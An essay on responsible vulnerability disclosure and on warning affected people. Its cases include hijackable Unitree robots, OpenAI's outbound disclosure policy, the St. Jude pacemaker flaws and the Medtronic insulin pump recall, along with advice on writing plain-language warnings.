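When the force did not reply, there were several other people and agencies to contact. The BBC named the robot's designer, Nathan Wallace, and the chief inspector who spoke for the trial. It also reported that the results would go to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, which could have warned other forces considering the same robot. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could have confirmed the warning was genuine, since a police force has good reason to distrust an unexpected email from a hacker.

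None of the people affected needed the attack code, but the force needed to know that a stranger nearby could take over the robot and that no fix existed. It could then have kept the robot away from people, or stopped the trial for a week while someone checked the claim, neither of which passers-by could have done.

### A better response in 2026

The following year, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a different way to take over the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid sold for research. This time Unitree cooperated. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

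| | 2025 disclosure | 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Models known to be affected | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU |
| Unitree's response | Two months of replies, then silence | Cooperation and payment |
| Bounty | None recorded | $5,000 by August, $6,700 by December |
| Repaired before publication | No repair confirmed | A missing ownership check in the cloud service |
| After publication | A promise of fixes, and updates that did not work | New firmware, which Laflamme has not tested |

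A G1 weighs about 90 pounds, and Laflamme warned that an attacker could turn off its collision detection. The July change to Unitree's cloud service stopped strangers from getting the key to someone else's robot, which broke the attack as he had demonstrated it, but anyone who already had a robot's key could still use it. When he published on 27 August, no one had confirmed which firmware version, if any, fixed either of the two vulnerabilities he had found, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). He had shown the attack spreading between only two robots in one room, and no one had confirmed whether it affected other models.

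Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, five days after Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that the firmware was said to block the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked. If he knew the firmware was days away, he should have waited for it. He could test it more easily than any owner because he already has the attack, and a lab that has earned a bounty from a vulnerability can reasonably be expected to test the fix.

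The 2025 publication may have helped Unitree improve, but the company had created its security address and advertised for security staff before September. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may have worried about security.

Makris had stopped giving Unitree notice by then. In February 2026 he published a weakness in how its robots check firmware updates, along with a tool that exploited it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says that nobody had tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". Makris had first approached AHA! 58 days before publication, which was enough time for someone to send Unitree a report. His frustration was understandable, but the consequences fell on Unitree's customers, and within months Unitree was fixing the flaws that Laflamme had found. A lab that has had a bad experience with a maker should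 still send a report, perhaps through someone else and with a shorter wait before publishing.

### Who else a lab can tell

The best next step is usually to contact a coordinator, such as CERT/CC or a national computer emergency response team (CERT). Coordinators can find the right person at a company, check a claim and put their reputation behind it. They can also publish when they know of no fix, as Spain's agency did with the Vision 60 robot dog. Makris and Finisterre's log shows no contact with a coordinator before publication, so they may have missed a chance to reach both Unitree and the police.

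Regulators can force a company to answer questions, but each covers only part of the problem. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argued that data transmissions from Unitree's G1 robot broke European privacy law, which requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and an explanation to the people concerned. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that data sent to servers in China might include sound, images and maps. Unitree said, according to Pandaily's *Unitree robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*, that connected robots sent only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. A privacy regulator could demand records to find out what the robots sent, but might have no power over physical safety problems, such as a robot walking into someone.

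Political attention can also produce a response that doesn't help owners. After researchers found a flaw in Unitree's older Go1 robot dog in 2025, the chair of a US House committee called it "intentional", according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he couldn't tell whether Unitree's flaws were deliberate or careless. Antipov's *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (2026), published on a Russian security site, reported that the United States barred sales of Chinese humanoid robots in July 2026 over fears that included hijacking, data theft and tampered updates. A sales ban protects future buyers but doesn't repair a robot that a university already owns. A lab that goes to a regulator should therefore ask for a repair or a recall, and say only what it can prove about the maker's motives.

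Deployers can act fastest, because they can switch a robot off without waiting for a patch. A lab can look for them in news reports, public contracts and the maker's advertising. User groups reach people the lab can't identify, such as hobbyists and school robotics clubs. But anything posted to a large group is effectively public, so the lab should give these groups the protective steps and leave out the attack method.

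After that, only a public announcement will reach the remaining owners. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) makes the usual argument that when private disclosure fails, a public release can inform people and point them to workarounds. That is a good reason to publish a warning, but it justifies publishing the attack only if people need it to protect themselves.

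The lab can pursue these routes at the same time. If a robot could injure someone tomorrow, the lab should call the deployer the same day it writes to the maker.

### OpenAI's rules for publishing without consent

AI companies that search other people's software for vulnerabilities need to decide in advance what they will do about silence. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dated two days after the Unitree publication, keeps reports private by default and usually requires the maker's consent before publication. OpenAI allows itself to publish without consent in five circumstances:

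- There is credible evidence that attackers are using the vulnerability.
- Contacting the maker may be futile, for example because it can't be reached or doesn't respond.
- The maker is unlikely to take appropriate action, or has not acted diligently after receiving notice.
- Publication is essential to protect the public interest, or to keep OpenAI, its users or anyone else from harm to such things as their safety, privacy or property.
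- The law requires publication.

OpenAI may also tell CERTs, the US agency CISA and similar bodies without the maker's consent, whether or not it also tells the maker. Under such a policy, a lab with Makris and Finisterre's evidence could have gone to a coordinator in July, or published.

The policy permits OpenAI to warn people but doesn't require it to. OpenAI doesn't commit to strict deadlines, reserves the right to depart from its own procedures, and states that the policy does not "confer rights, or form the basis for reliance by any party". The owner of a vulnerable robot couldn't use the policy to demand a warning, or to complain if OpenAI waited two years. Companies often write such disclaimers to avoid lawsuits, and flexibility can help when a repair is nearly ready, but the people affected depend entirely on OpenAI's judgement.

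OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product and alerts its own teams if it does. This is sensible, but it lets OpenAI protect itself while other users wait. A fairer policy would set a date by which OpenAI must either warn other users or record why it has not.

### What AI vendors promise

Many labs will deal with makers that have said little about how they handle reports. Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 AI vendors in their 2025 study into three groups:

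| Approach | Vendors | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | They state how to report at least some AI vulnerabilities |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | They accept reports, but their policies do not address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | They have no reporting channel, or refuse AI reports |

The labels "restrictive," "silent" and "proactive" can mislead. Only seven of the restrictive vendors explicitly refused reports of AI vulnerabilities. The researchers could not find a reporting channel for the other 96, some of which may be young companies that would welcome an email. A vendor with a silent policy may still fix AI vulnerabilities that the policy doesn't mention, as the code editor Cursor has. Only nine of the proactive vendors gave active support, such as testing guides or clear definitions.

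A lab also needs to know when to expect an answer. About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI committed to response times or similar service terms, compared with 31% of those that didn't mention AI. Without such a commitment, a lab can't easily tell whether a company is slow or has decided to ignore it.

The study covers AI vendors in general, so its percentages may not hold for robot makers. Some robot makers have public channels for reporting flaws. UBTECH gives an email address in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and warns that it may overlook reports sent elsewhere. Unitree had no such address when Finisterre first wrote. The home-robot maker ECOVACS pays no reward if technical details were public before the researcher submitted them. This rule discourages people from publishing an attack before reporting it, but a lab could warn owners without giving technical details and still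 receive the reward.

### Legal threats

A researcher who finds a serious vulnerability may be afraid to tell the maker about it. In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree said that hackers had "illegally obtained" a key connected with the Go1 flaw. A researcher who reads that statement might want a lawyer before reporting anything else to Unitree, even though the statement isn't a lawsuit.

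A safe harbour from the maker reduces the researcher's legal risk. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI offered one, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Only about a fifth of all 264 vendors offered one, including those with no policy at all. Many policies also required researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any, which leaves unclear whether researchers can legally copy a key from their own robot.

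The Go1 key belonged to a cloud service run by another company, so even a clear promise from Unitree would not have stopped that company from suing, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Researchers also have to accept conditions. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting*, for example, requires them to agree not to put people at risk or interfere with products they don't own. Those conditions protect bystanders, and a lab should follow them anyway.

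Legal risk can leave affected people worse off even if nobody sues. A lab may decide not to count the exposed robots because that would involve contacting strangers' machines, and it may avoid testing a patch on a customer's robot. It may also say nothing to the maker until the day of publication, so that the maker has no time to seek a court order, as Volkswagen did. This protects the researchers, but users have no chance of getting a fix before the flaw is public.

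A lab can reduce its legal risk and still warn people. It can test only equipment it owns, record what it did, get legal advice before the first email, and ask a coordinator to send the report. If it receives a legal threat anyway, it may have to withhold details that a court could punish it for publishing. It should still try to tell deployers that a danger exists and what to switch off.

### Do deadlines protect users?

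Supporters of fixed deadlines argue that makers repair vulnerabilities sooner when they know publication is coming. A deadline also keeps a maker from delaying a warning indefinitely by asking for more time. The 2025 Unitree researchers never set a deadline. A 90-day period from first contact would have ended on 12 August, after Makris had released the keys and 39 days before full publication.

Recent cases give the argument some support. SharkNinja patched its vacuums a week after tokay0 published his analysis, and Unitree released firmware five days after Laflamme published. Both companies may already have scheduled their repairs, so the timing doesn't prove that publication caused them.

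The 2025 case is less encouraging. Publication quickly produced a statement, but the updates AHA! checked in October didn't fix the vulnerability. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) described the reviewer Benn Jordan making a Unitree robot dog run commands of his choice. In September, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch for the 2025 vulnerability, and that the weak design remained in production firmware. Laflamme's work complicates the claim about firmware, because the G1 EDU he attacked used a key specific to that robot, which Unitree's cloud helped to protect. Unitree may have replaced the shared keys on that model without announcing it.

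Whether a deadline helps depends on how many makers miss it and what the lab publishes when they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker under no pressure takes 12 months to fix a vulnerability, and that attackers who find it independently injure one person a month. The total is 12 injuries. Now suppose the lab sets a three-month deadline. If the maker misses it, the lab publishes the full method, attacks injure 10 people a month, and the fix takes another six months. The expected total is

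3 + (chance that the maker misses the deadline × 6 × 10).

The deadline reduces injuries only if that chance is below 15%. If the lab publishes a warning without the method, and attacks then injure two people a month instead of ten, the deadline reduces injuries as long as the chance is below 75%. This assumes that users install the fix at once and that a warning puts as much pressure on the maker as the full method would. A warning may be enough to move a company that mainly fears bad publicity, but a company that doubts the finding may respond only to working code.

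Some repairs also can't be finished before a deadline. If Unitree needed years to redesign its robots, publishing the attack after 90 days would have exposed owners for most of that time. But a maker that asks for years should have to show why and offer owners some protection in the meantime, such as a way to turn off the vulnerable feature. Unitree's claim is hard to reconcile with its statement two months later that most of the fixes were complete, unless the two statements referred to different problems.

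A lab should set a date for telling users that a danger exists, and decide separately when to publish the method. It can grant a short extension if the maker shows it a working patch and a release date. If a robot is already hurting people, the lab should warn users without waiting for the deadline.

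## Warning people who cannot fix the flaw themselves

A patient who depends on a pacemaker can't switch it off while the maker works on a repair, as the owner of a robot dog can, and only a doctor or technician can update it. In 2016, American patients learned that strangers might be able to interfere with their heart implants, and the people who told them stood to make money from the news.

### The St. Jude heart devices

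MedSec, a healthcare security firm, tested heart devices from the major manufacturers and was most alarmed by St. Jude Medical's. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The two firms made the findings public on 25 August 2016, before St. Jude had a fix. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day, according to *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016).

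Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reproduces the report, which describes one attack that made implants malfunction and another that drained their batteries. Both relied on weaknesses in Merlin@home, a bedside monitor that sends an implant's readings to the patient's doctor. Used monitors cost no more than $35 on eBay, and an attacker could reach an implant from about 50 feet away.

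The firms disclosed that MedSec's pay depended on Muddy Waters' investment profits. They had not gone to St. Jude first because its devices still had serious weaknesses after a US government investigation in 2014, and they doubted the company would put patients before profits. They withheld the technical details, promised regulators a version of the report, and wrote that they knew of no imminent threat to patients.

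Within a week, University of Michigan researchers had repeated some of the experiments and reached "strikingly different conclusions", according to the university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). They argued that the evidence didn't prove the vulnerabilities existed, which doesn't mean the devices were safe. St. Jude then sued both firms, accusing them of deliberately spreading false information to lower its share price, as Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reported.

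In October the security firm Bishop Fox, reporting for the defendants, called their claims "by and large, accurate", according to Lincoln Daily News. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who worked on that review, describes it in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. In less than three hours, his team modified a bedside monitor and used it to send shock commands from several feet away to a defibrillator, an implant that can restart a failing heart. Muddy Waters' lawyers had retained the team, so it was hardly neutral, but it had reproduced the attack itself. The Michigan researchers had instead looked at error messages that the August report offered as evidence of a malfunction, so both teams could be right.

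The FDA, the US medical regulator, confirmed vulnerabilities in St. Jude's bedside monitor in January 2017 and in its pacemakers that August. By then Abbott had bought St. Jude. The monitors received a software patch automatically, but about 465,000 Americans with affected pacemakers had to visit a clinic to get one.

### Profiting from disclosure

The strongest point in MedSec's favour is that the vulnerabilities were real and St. Jude repaired them, with the first patch coming less than five months after the report. Security firms also need money to pay their staff. Neither point justifies the way MedSec earned its money here.

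Unlike a researcher who earns a bug bounty, a short seller profits most when investors are surprised and the manufacturer has no answer ready, so a private report to St. Jude would probably have reduced the profit. The arrangement also made it profitable to alarm investors. Muddy Waters saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and rebuilt its devices. A year later, the FDA did classify the pacemaker update as a recall, but the update took three minutes per patient and came preinstalled on new pacemakers.

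Patients had no way to tell how much of the warning was meant for investors. Disclosing the payment helped readers treat the warning with scepticism, but it didn't help patients decide whether to unplug a monitor. A lab should therefore refuse any payment that grows with public fear or depends on surprising the maker. If it distrusts the maker, it can go to a regulator or a coordinator. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) describes how Johnson & Johnson and the researcher Jay Radcliffe worked together on a later insulin pump disclosure.

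### Why a patient might refuse the update

BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the FDA's announcement. The vulnerabilities could let a stranger drain a pacemaker's battery or change its pacing, though the FDA knew of no patient whom this had harmed. During the update, the pacemaker would run in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. St. Jude's earlier updates had occasionally gone wrong:

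| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases if all 465,000 patients updated |
|---|---|---|
| The old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The patient's settings are lost | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working | 0.003% | About 14 |

The update makes a patient safer if

reduction in the chance of attack × harm from an attack > chance of malfunction × harm from a malfunction.

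If we assume that an attack would be as harmful as a dead pacemaker, and we ignore the less serious malfunctions, the update is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 3 attacks per 100,000 patients. Unlike the patients in Scenario A, whose implant nobody could repair, these patients had a remedy, but it could be more dangerous than the flaw.

Nobody knew the chance of an attack. Steven Zweibel, a heart specialist at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, spoke of "a one-in-a-billion chance" in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. If he was right, the update was far riskier than going without it, but he was giving an impression with no measurement to support it. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the risk from the vulnerabilities "unacceptable" and warned doctors not to assume it was too small to matter. Muddy Waters had written of "low level hackers", while CISA concluded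 in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) that an attacker would need to be nearby and highly skilled.

Whether the update is worth the risk also depends on the patient. Someone whose heart can't beat properly without the pacemaker has the most to lose from both a failed update and an attack. The FDA advised doctors to consider updating these patients' pacemakers where backup pacing was available, in case the update failed. A patient whose pacemaker is due for replacement next year gains little from the update, but a prominent politician may have more reason to accept it. In 2007, doctors turned off the wireless features of Vice President Dick Cheney's implant for fear of an attack.

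### How many patients took it

Most patients with affected pacemakers didn't get the update. In a study of 10,854 of them, about a quarter did, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?*. In a Canadian study, six of 155 patients (3.9%) did. Younger patients, men and those with newer implants were more likely to update. The suggested explanation is that they would live with the risk for longer. That makes sense for younger patients and those with newer implants, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between men and women.

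Woods and colleagues, citing the larger study (Saxon and colleagues, 2018), report that patients had the update at their next clinic visit and that no pacing failures followed. That is reassuring, but a quarter of 10,854 is only about 2,700 updates. Even if 1 update in 900 caused a failure, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,700. The study therefore couldn't confirm St. Jude's much lower figure of 3 in 100,000.

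Doctors' advice also contributed to the low uptake. The cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell and Zweibel's hospital both advised against the update. By October 2017, the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none involving serious harm. Some doctors avoided the subject, including John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Kentucky, who said he would discuss the update only if a patient asked.

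Mandrola may have been right about the medical risk, but patients can't choose whether to get an update they don't know about. John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York State, thought an attack on him unlikely but still chose the update because he would "rather be safe than sorry". Another patient could reasonably refuse it given the same facts. Doctors should tell patients about the update and what they recommend, which takes a few minutes at a visit the patient is already making.

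The uptake figure matters for a lab's own plans. The earlier invented example needed 93% uptake to break even, and a lab that had expected that much for these pacemakers would have been badly wrong.

### What a useful warning contains

In 2021, after consulting a committee of patient advisers and testing messages on members of the public, the FDA published *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (2021). Its advice and the pacemaker case together suggest six things that a warning should cover:

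- Who is affected. The product's name belongs in the title, followed by a way to check the model or version.
- How likely harm is. Readers need to know whether anyone has attacked and what an attacker would need, such as being in the same room.
- What to do. The main instruction goes near the top. If people don't need to do anything, the warning should state that, or they may think someone forgot to include the instructions.
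- What not to do. In 2017 the FDA told doctors not to remove working pacemakers as a precaution, which may have spared some patients an operation.
- What is unknown, and why. "No known attacks" is more accurate than "no attacks" when the device couldn't have detected one.
- Whom to ask, with a phone number as well as a web address.

A severity rating can't replace an estimate of likelihood. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviewed all 18 cybersecurity communications that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Menon classed the vulnerabilities in 17 as high severity, but the FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths from any of the 18. A patient who sees "high" will probably take it to mean that their own danger is high, but the word describes how bad a successful attack could be. The FDA also points out that the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities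 was not designed to measure risks to patients.

Menon describes a surge in these communications, with 4 up to the end of 2017 and 14 afterwards. The second period was longer, so the annual rate rose less sharply, from about 0.9 to 2. The review did not include patients' views and can't show whether the warnings helped them.

In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 American adults to imagine choosing a pacemaker, then told them that someone had found a vulnerability in it. Participants could turn off its internet connection, but their doctors would then lose remote monitoring and might miss an emergency. When the chance of attack was described as low both before and after the discovery, 33.9% said they were likely to disconnect. That share was 45.2% when the chance was described as uncertain both times, and 52.1% when it rose from low to high.

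Admitting uncertainty may therefore lead more people to give up something useful. That is a good reason for a lab to explain what it does know, but it doesn't entitle the lab to call a risk low when it doesn't know. Before the vulnerability was announced, 77.6% of participants wanted to know how to reduce the chance of an attack, 75.4% wanted to know the worst that could happen, and only 7.4% needed no more information.

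The FDA's test readers preferred short messages, but in the experiment a detailed letter attributed to the FDA slightly increased confidence in the device's security. A lab can accommodate both findings by putting the instructions on the first page and the explanation on the second. Confidence is a limited measure of success, because a person can feel reassured and still do the wrong thing. The experiment's participants were also answering an online survey about an imaginary illness, so real patients might react differently.

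### Rewriting a notice about a care robot

Suppose a lab finds a vulnerability in the Carrow H2, an invented home robot that brings older people their medicines and calls for help if they fall. Its technical notice reads:

> The Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) provisioning service on the Carrow H2 does not authenticate users properly in any firmware version, so an attacker within Bluetooth range can access the camera feed and issue motion commands. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.1. Disabling BLE provisioning mitigates the flaw, and a vendor patch is pending.

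An engineer could act on this, but most of the robot's users couldn't. A plain warning from the maker, written with the lab's help, might read:

> Please turn off Easy Connect on your Carrow H2 home robot today. A stranger close to your home could look through the robot's camera or make the robot move. This affects every Carrow H2. We don't know of anyone who has done this, but the robot keeps no record that would show it. On the robot's screen, press Menu, then Connections, then turn Easy Connect off. The robot will still bring your medicines and call for help if you fall. If you can't change the setting yourself, ask a carer or phone us and we will arrange a visit. Please don't unplug the robot if you depend on it. If it moves when it shouldn't, press the red button, keep away from the robot and phone us. We will help you arrange another way to get your medicines. We are working on a permanent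 repair but don't know when it will be ready. We will write again by 1 March, even if we have no news. You can phone us at any time on the number printed under the screen. We will never ask for your password or money.

The plain version is longer because it answers questions an engineer wouldn't need to ask. It leaves out the severity score and any nickname for the vulnerability, which the FDA's test readers mistook for the name of a device. It does say that the weakness is in Easy Connect, because readers need to know which feature to turn off.

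Before the maker sends the warning, the lab should try it on a few people who use such a robot. The lab could hand them the warning and see whether they find the right menu without help. Asking whether they understand it isn't enough, because people often say yes to be polite.

### Reaching people

The FDA's participants considered email, text messages and television reliable, while some distrusted social media, and no channel reaches everyone. A text reaches a patient within seconds, but it can get people used to acting on messages that a fraudster could imitate. The FDA suggests adding a reminder not to share personal information by text. The care robot's maker could have the robot read the warning aloud and show it on the screen, and could then phone anyone who hasn't changed the setting after a week.

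The FDA advised against machine translation in 2021 because it could misinform readers. Translation software has improved since then, but a fluent speaker should still check any instruction that could leave someone without their medicines. If a translation will take another day, the English notice should include a message in the other language that a translation is coming. A blind user needs text that a screen reader can read, and a deaf user needs an alternative to the phone line. Someone with dementia may need a carer to receive the warning and act on it.

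People who bought a device second-hand are often missing from the maker's records. The trade in used bedside monitors gave attackers cheap equipment and left some monitors with owners St. Jude didn't know about. In 2019, when the FDA warned about wireless weaknesses in Medtronic's heart devices, it told patients to use only monitors from their healthcare provider. A robot maker could show a warning the next time the machine connects and ask resale sites to message past buyers. Repair shops and charities that lend equipment can reach some other owners.

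Other people don't know the device is there. A cleaner may never have noticed the robot's camera, and a tenant may not know what the landlord has installed. The warning can include a request that the household tell regular visitors, and a sticker on the robot can alert everyone else.

Patients can also use a device with an affected component without knowing it. Five of the 18 FDA communications that Menon reviewed concerned software or wireless technology found in many different products. A patient can't be expected to know which operating system runs an infusion pump. Makers have to list the products that contain the component before a public warning can help patients, and a lab can press them to do so.

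### Who has to warn by law

The FDA's advice on warnings isn't binding. A 2023 US law requires medical device makers to plan for and disclose vulnerabilities, according to Menon, but the FDA can't make a patient accept an update. In *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations*, Torgersen, Schulz and colleagues (2024) found no standard guidelines for discussing cybersecurity when patients consent to a heart implant, so it is mainly up to each doctor whether to raise it.

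The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives makers a more direct duty to users. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, a national response team may warn them instead. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 11 September 2026 to most connected products sold in the EU.

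This duty leaves several gaps for a lab to fill. It doesn't apply when only the lab has used the vulnerability, so the owners of the Carrow H2 would have no right to a notice under this rule until someone attacked. It covers users, and a cleaner or visitor may not count as one. The Act also excludes medical devices covered by separate EU rules, which would include pacemakers.

The Act requires makers to inform users, so a lab that stays silent doesn't break it. The lab still has a moral duty to warn people, which matters most where the law requires nothing. The lab should ask the maker in writing who will warn each group and by what date, then arrange a warning for any group the maker leaves out.

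### After the warning

Advice that was sensible on the day of publication can later become harmful. In August 2016, the Chicago heart specialist Hemal Nayak, who advised MedSec and sat on its board, was telling his patients to unplug their bedside monitors. When the patch arrived in January, patients needed to keep their monitors plugged in to receive it (Fornell, 2017). Nayak then reversed his advice, suggesting in Healio's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt discussion on remote monitoring* (2017) that patients be phoned at home to check that their monitors were connected. A patient who had heard only the first warning would have had neither the patch nor remote monitoring.

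Partial repairs can also cause harm. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a woman whose Abbott defibrillator gave her shocks she didn't need. It had detected a possible cyberattack and switched to a backup mode that shocked any heart rate above 146 beats a minute, and she had a history of an irregular rhythm that took her heart above 150. Doctors restored her settings and updated the firmware. In almost 75% of the affected defibrillators, the implant still had the old firmware while the bedside monitor had the new software.

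No attacker was involved. As of 2024, Torgersen and colleagues knew of no public case of an attack on a patient with a heart implant, so a measure meant to protect patients from attackers had done more documented harm than attackers had. For other patients with these defibrillators, refusing the firmware might have looked cautious before her case, but it now carried a risk of its own. Doctors who had advised patients against updating needed to contact them again.

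A lab should correct mistakes in a warning through the same channels it used for the original, with the correction at the top. If the warning named the wrong model, some owners have worried needlessly and others still wrongly think they are safe. The lab should also issue a new notice when attacks begin, when a patch appears or when a patch turns out to be faulty.

The number of people who opened the notice doesn't show whether they are safer. The maker often knows how many devices have the update but may refuse to share the figure, as Abbott did in 2017. A lab can ask for it in advance, while they are negotiating a publication date and the maker still wants something from the lab. For the care robot, the useful figures are how many owners have turned off Easy Connect and how many unplugged the robot instead.

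A lab with three employees can't phone 465,000 patients, so it should phone 20 clinics a month after the warning and ask whether it arrived, what patients misunderstood and how many patients received the update. If half the clinics never saw the warning, the lab should ask the maker and the regulator to send it again by another route.

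## Giving affected people a say before publication

A lab that phones clinics after a warning can find out what patients misunderstood. If it talks to patients before publishing, it can also find out why some might not want the flaw fixed.

On 27 June 2019, the FDA warned that a stranger could connect wirelessly to some older insulin pumps and change the dose. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies can't make insulin, rely on such pumps to stay alive. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and too little causes dangerously high blood sugar. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the maker, Medtronic, couldn't update the pumps, so patients needed to replace them. Medtronic (2019) credited recent work by the researchers Billy Rios, Jonathan Butts and Jesse Young, who followed others with similar findings.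 The main facts of the recall were these:

- Models: the FDA listed the MiniMed 508 and the Paradigm 511, 512/712, 515/715 and 522/722 in every version, and the Paradigm 523/723 with software 2.4A or lower. It also listed several models sold only outside the United States.
- Patients: Medtronic had identified about 4,000 in the United States and was working with distributors to find more, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA issues new alert on Medtronic insulin pump security*.
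- Exchange: under Medtronic's terms, owners still in warranty could swap their pump for a newer MiniMed 670G. Others could buy a new pump through their insurance or pay $399 for a refurbished 670G. Gordon (2019), in *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked*, reported that the $399 offer would last until the end of the year.
- Reported harm: neither the FDA nor Medtronic knew of any.

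### Patients who relied on the flaw

In 2014, a few people with diabetes realised they could use the same weakness to control their own pumps. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a phone or small computer predicts where the level is heading and adjusts the pump's dose every few minutes. Users call this looping. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* cites estimates that more than 2,000 people worldwide use such self-built systems. A forum post, *Get a load of this*, credits much of the groundwork to Ben West, who spent five years working out how his pump communicated after Medtronic and the FDA refused to share the details.

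Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019) describes Doug Boss, a Texan IT worker whose glucose alarm had kept him from sleeping well for a decade. He had a new pump under warranty at home, but he met a Craigslist seller in a police-station car park to buy a discontinued one. Looping let him sleep through the night. Old pumps cost about $500, and experienced users warned buyers to avoid any with software that fixed the flaw.

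The recall therefore threatened the supply of pumps that these people wanted. In *FDA warns of security risks in certain Medtronic insulin pumps*, a thread on a diabetes forum, one user suspected Medtronic of trying to clear the market of pumps that could loop. Another doubted that many loopers would heed the warning. Loopers quoted in the comments on Naked Security's *Medtronic rushes to replace insulin pumps after flaws found* feared that clinics would have to return old pumps instead of passing them on. Another reader called the theory about Medtronic's motives ridiculous because recalls cost companies money. Nobody in either discussion produced evidence for the theory.

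The loss was real but limited. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notification* left the decision to replace a pump to patients and their doctors, so loopers could keep theirs. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* dates Loop's support for another brand of pump, the Omnipod, to April 2019, two months before the recall. But Medtronic also told every patient not to connect the old pumps to unauthorised devices or software, and following that advice would have meant Boss going back to the alarms.

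### What a lab might not know without asking

A lab that tested one of these pumps on a bench would have learned how an attack worked, but not that some owners had connected the pump to an algorithm, a practice called looping. Diabettech's *Inside the Medtronic recall*, written for people who use such systems, argues that looping changes the danger. The pump delivers 1.5 units of insulin a minute, so the maximum single dose of 25 units takes almost 17 minutes. The algorithm would detect the extra insulin and stop the background supply. That might reduce the harm, but it can't remove insulin already in the body, and a sleeping person might not notice the attack. A lab that knew about looping could have tested a pump with the algorithm running to find out how much protection it gave.

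Patients could also have told the lab what they would lose besides money by switching to a replacement. The 670G also adjusts insulin automatically, but loopers told Nextgov that their own systems let them choose their target glucose level and preferred sensor. They valued these choices enough to accept equipment that might break and that nobody would repair. Their enthusiasm went beyond the medical evidence for looping, since Nextgov could cite only one small study and many anecdotes.

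When asked which risk they would choose, some users said everyday problems worried them more than an attack. Boss worried more about forgetting to record a cup of coffee, which would raise his blood sugar, than about a stranger taking over his pump. Dragan1, in *Medtronic pump users*, was far more concerned about a bent cannula, the thin tube that carries insulin under the skin. He asked Rios and Butts to investigate whether someone could attack the Loop app on his phone over the internet and so control his pump from anywhere, and he offered the community's help in fixing whatever they found. It was a good suggestion because an internet attack could reach many people at once, while an attacker using the pump's radio has to stand near each victim.

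Boss and Dragan1 can't speak for everyone. A patient living with a violent partner is within radio range of an attacker every night, and the partner can probably read the pump's serial number. That patient might gladly give up looping for a pump that rejects unauthorized commands.

Talking to both groups could have led the lab to a better remedy. Loopers need a pump that accepts commands from software they choose, but it doesn't have to accept them from anyone else. Nextgov reports that the manufacturer of Dana pumps consulted the looping community while developing the latest version, and that the non-profit Tidepool was working towards an approved version of Loop. Along with its warning about the old pumps, the lab could have recommended a secure connection that the patient controls.

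### Forms of consultation

The most useful time to ask such questions is before a lab has found a flaw, because there is nothing yet to leak. A lab planning to study insulin pumps could interview a dozen users about how they got their pump, what they have changed, what happened the last time it failed and what they would do without it.

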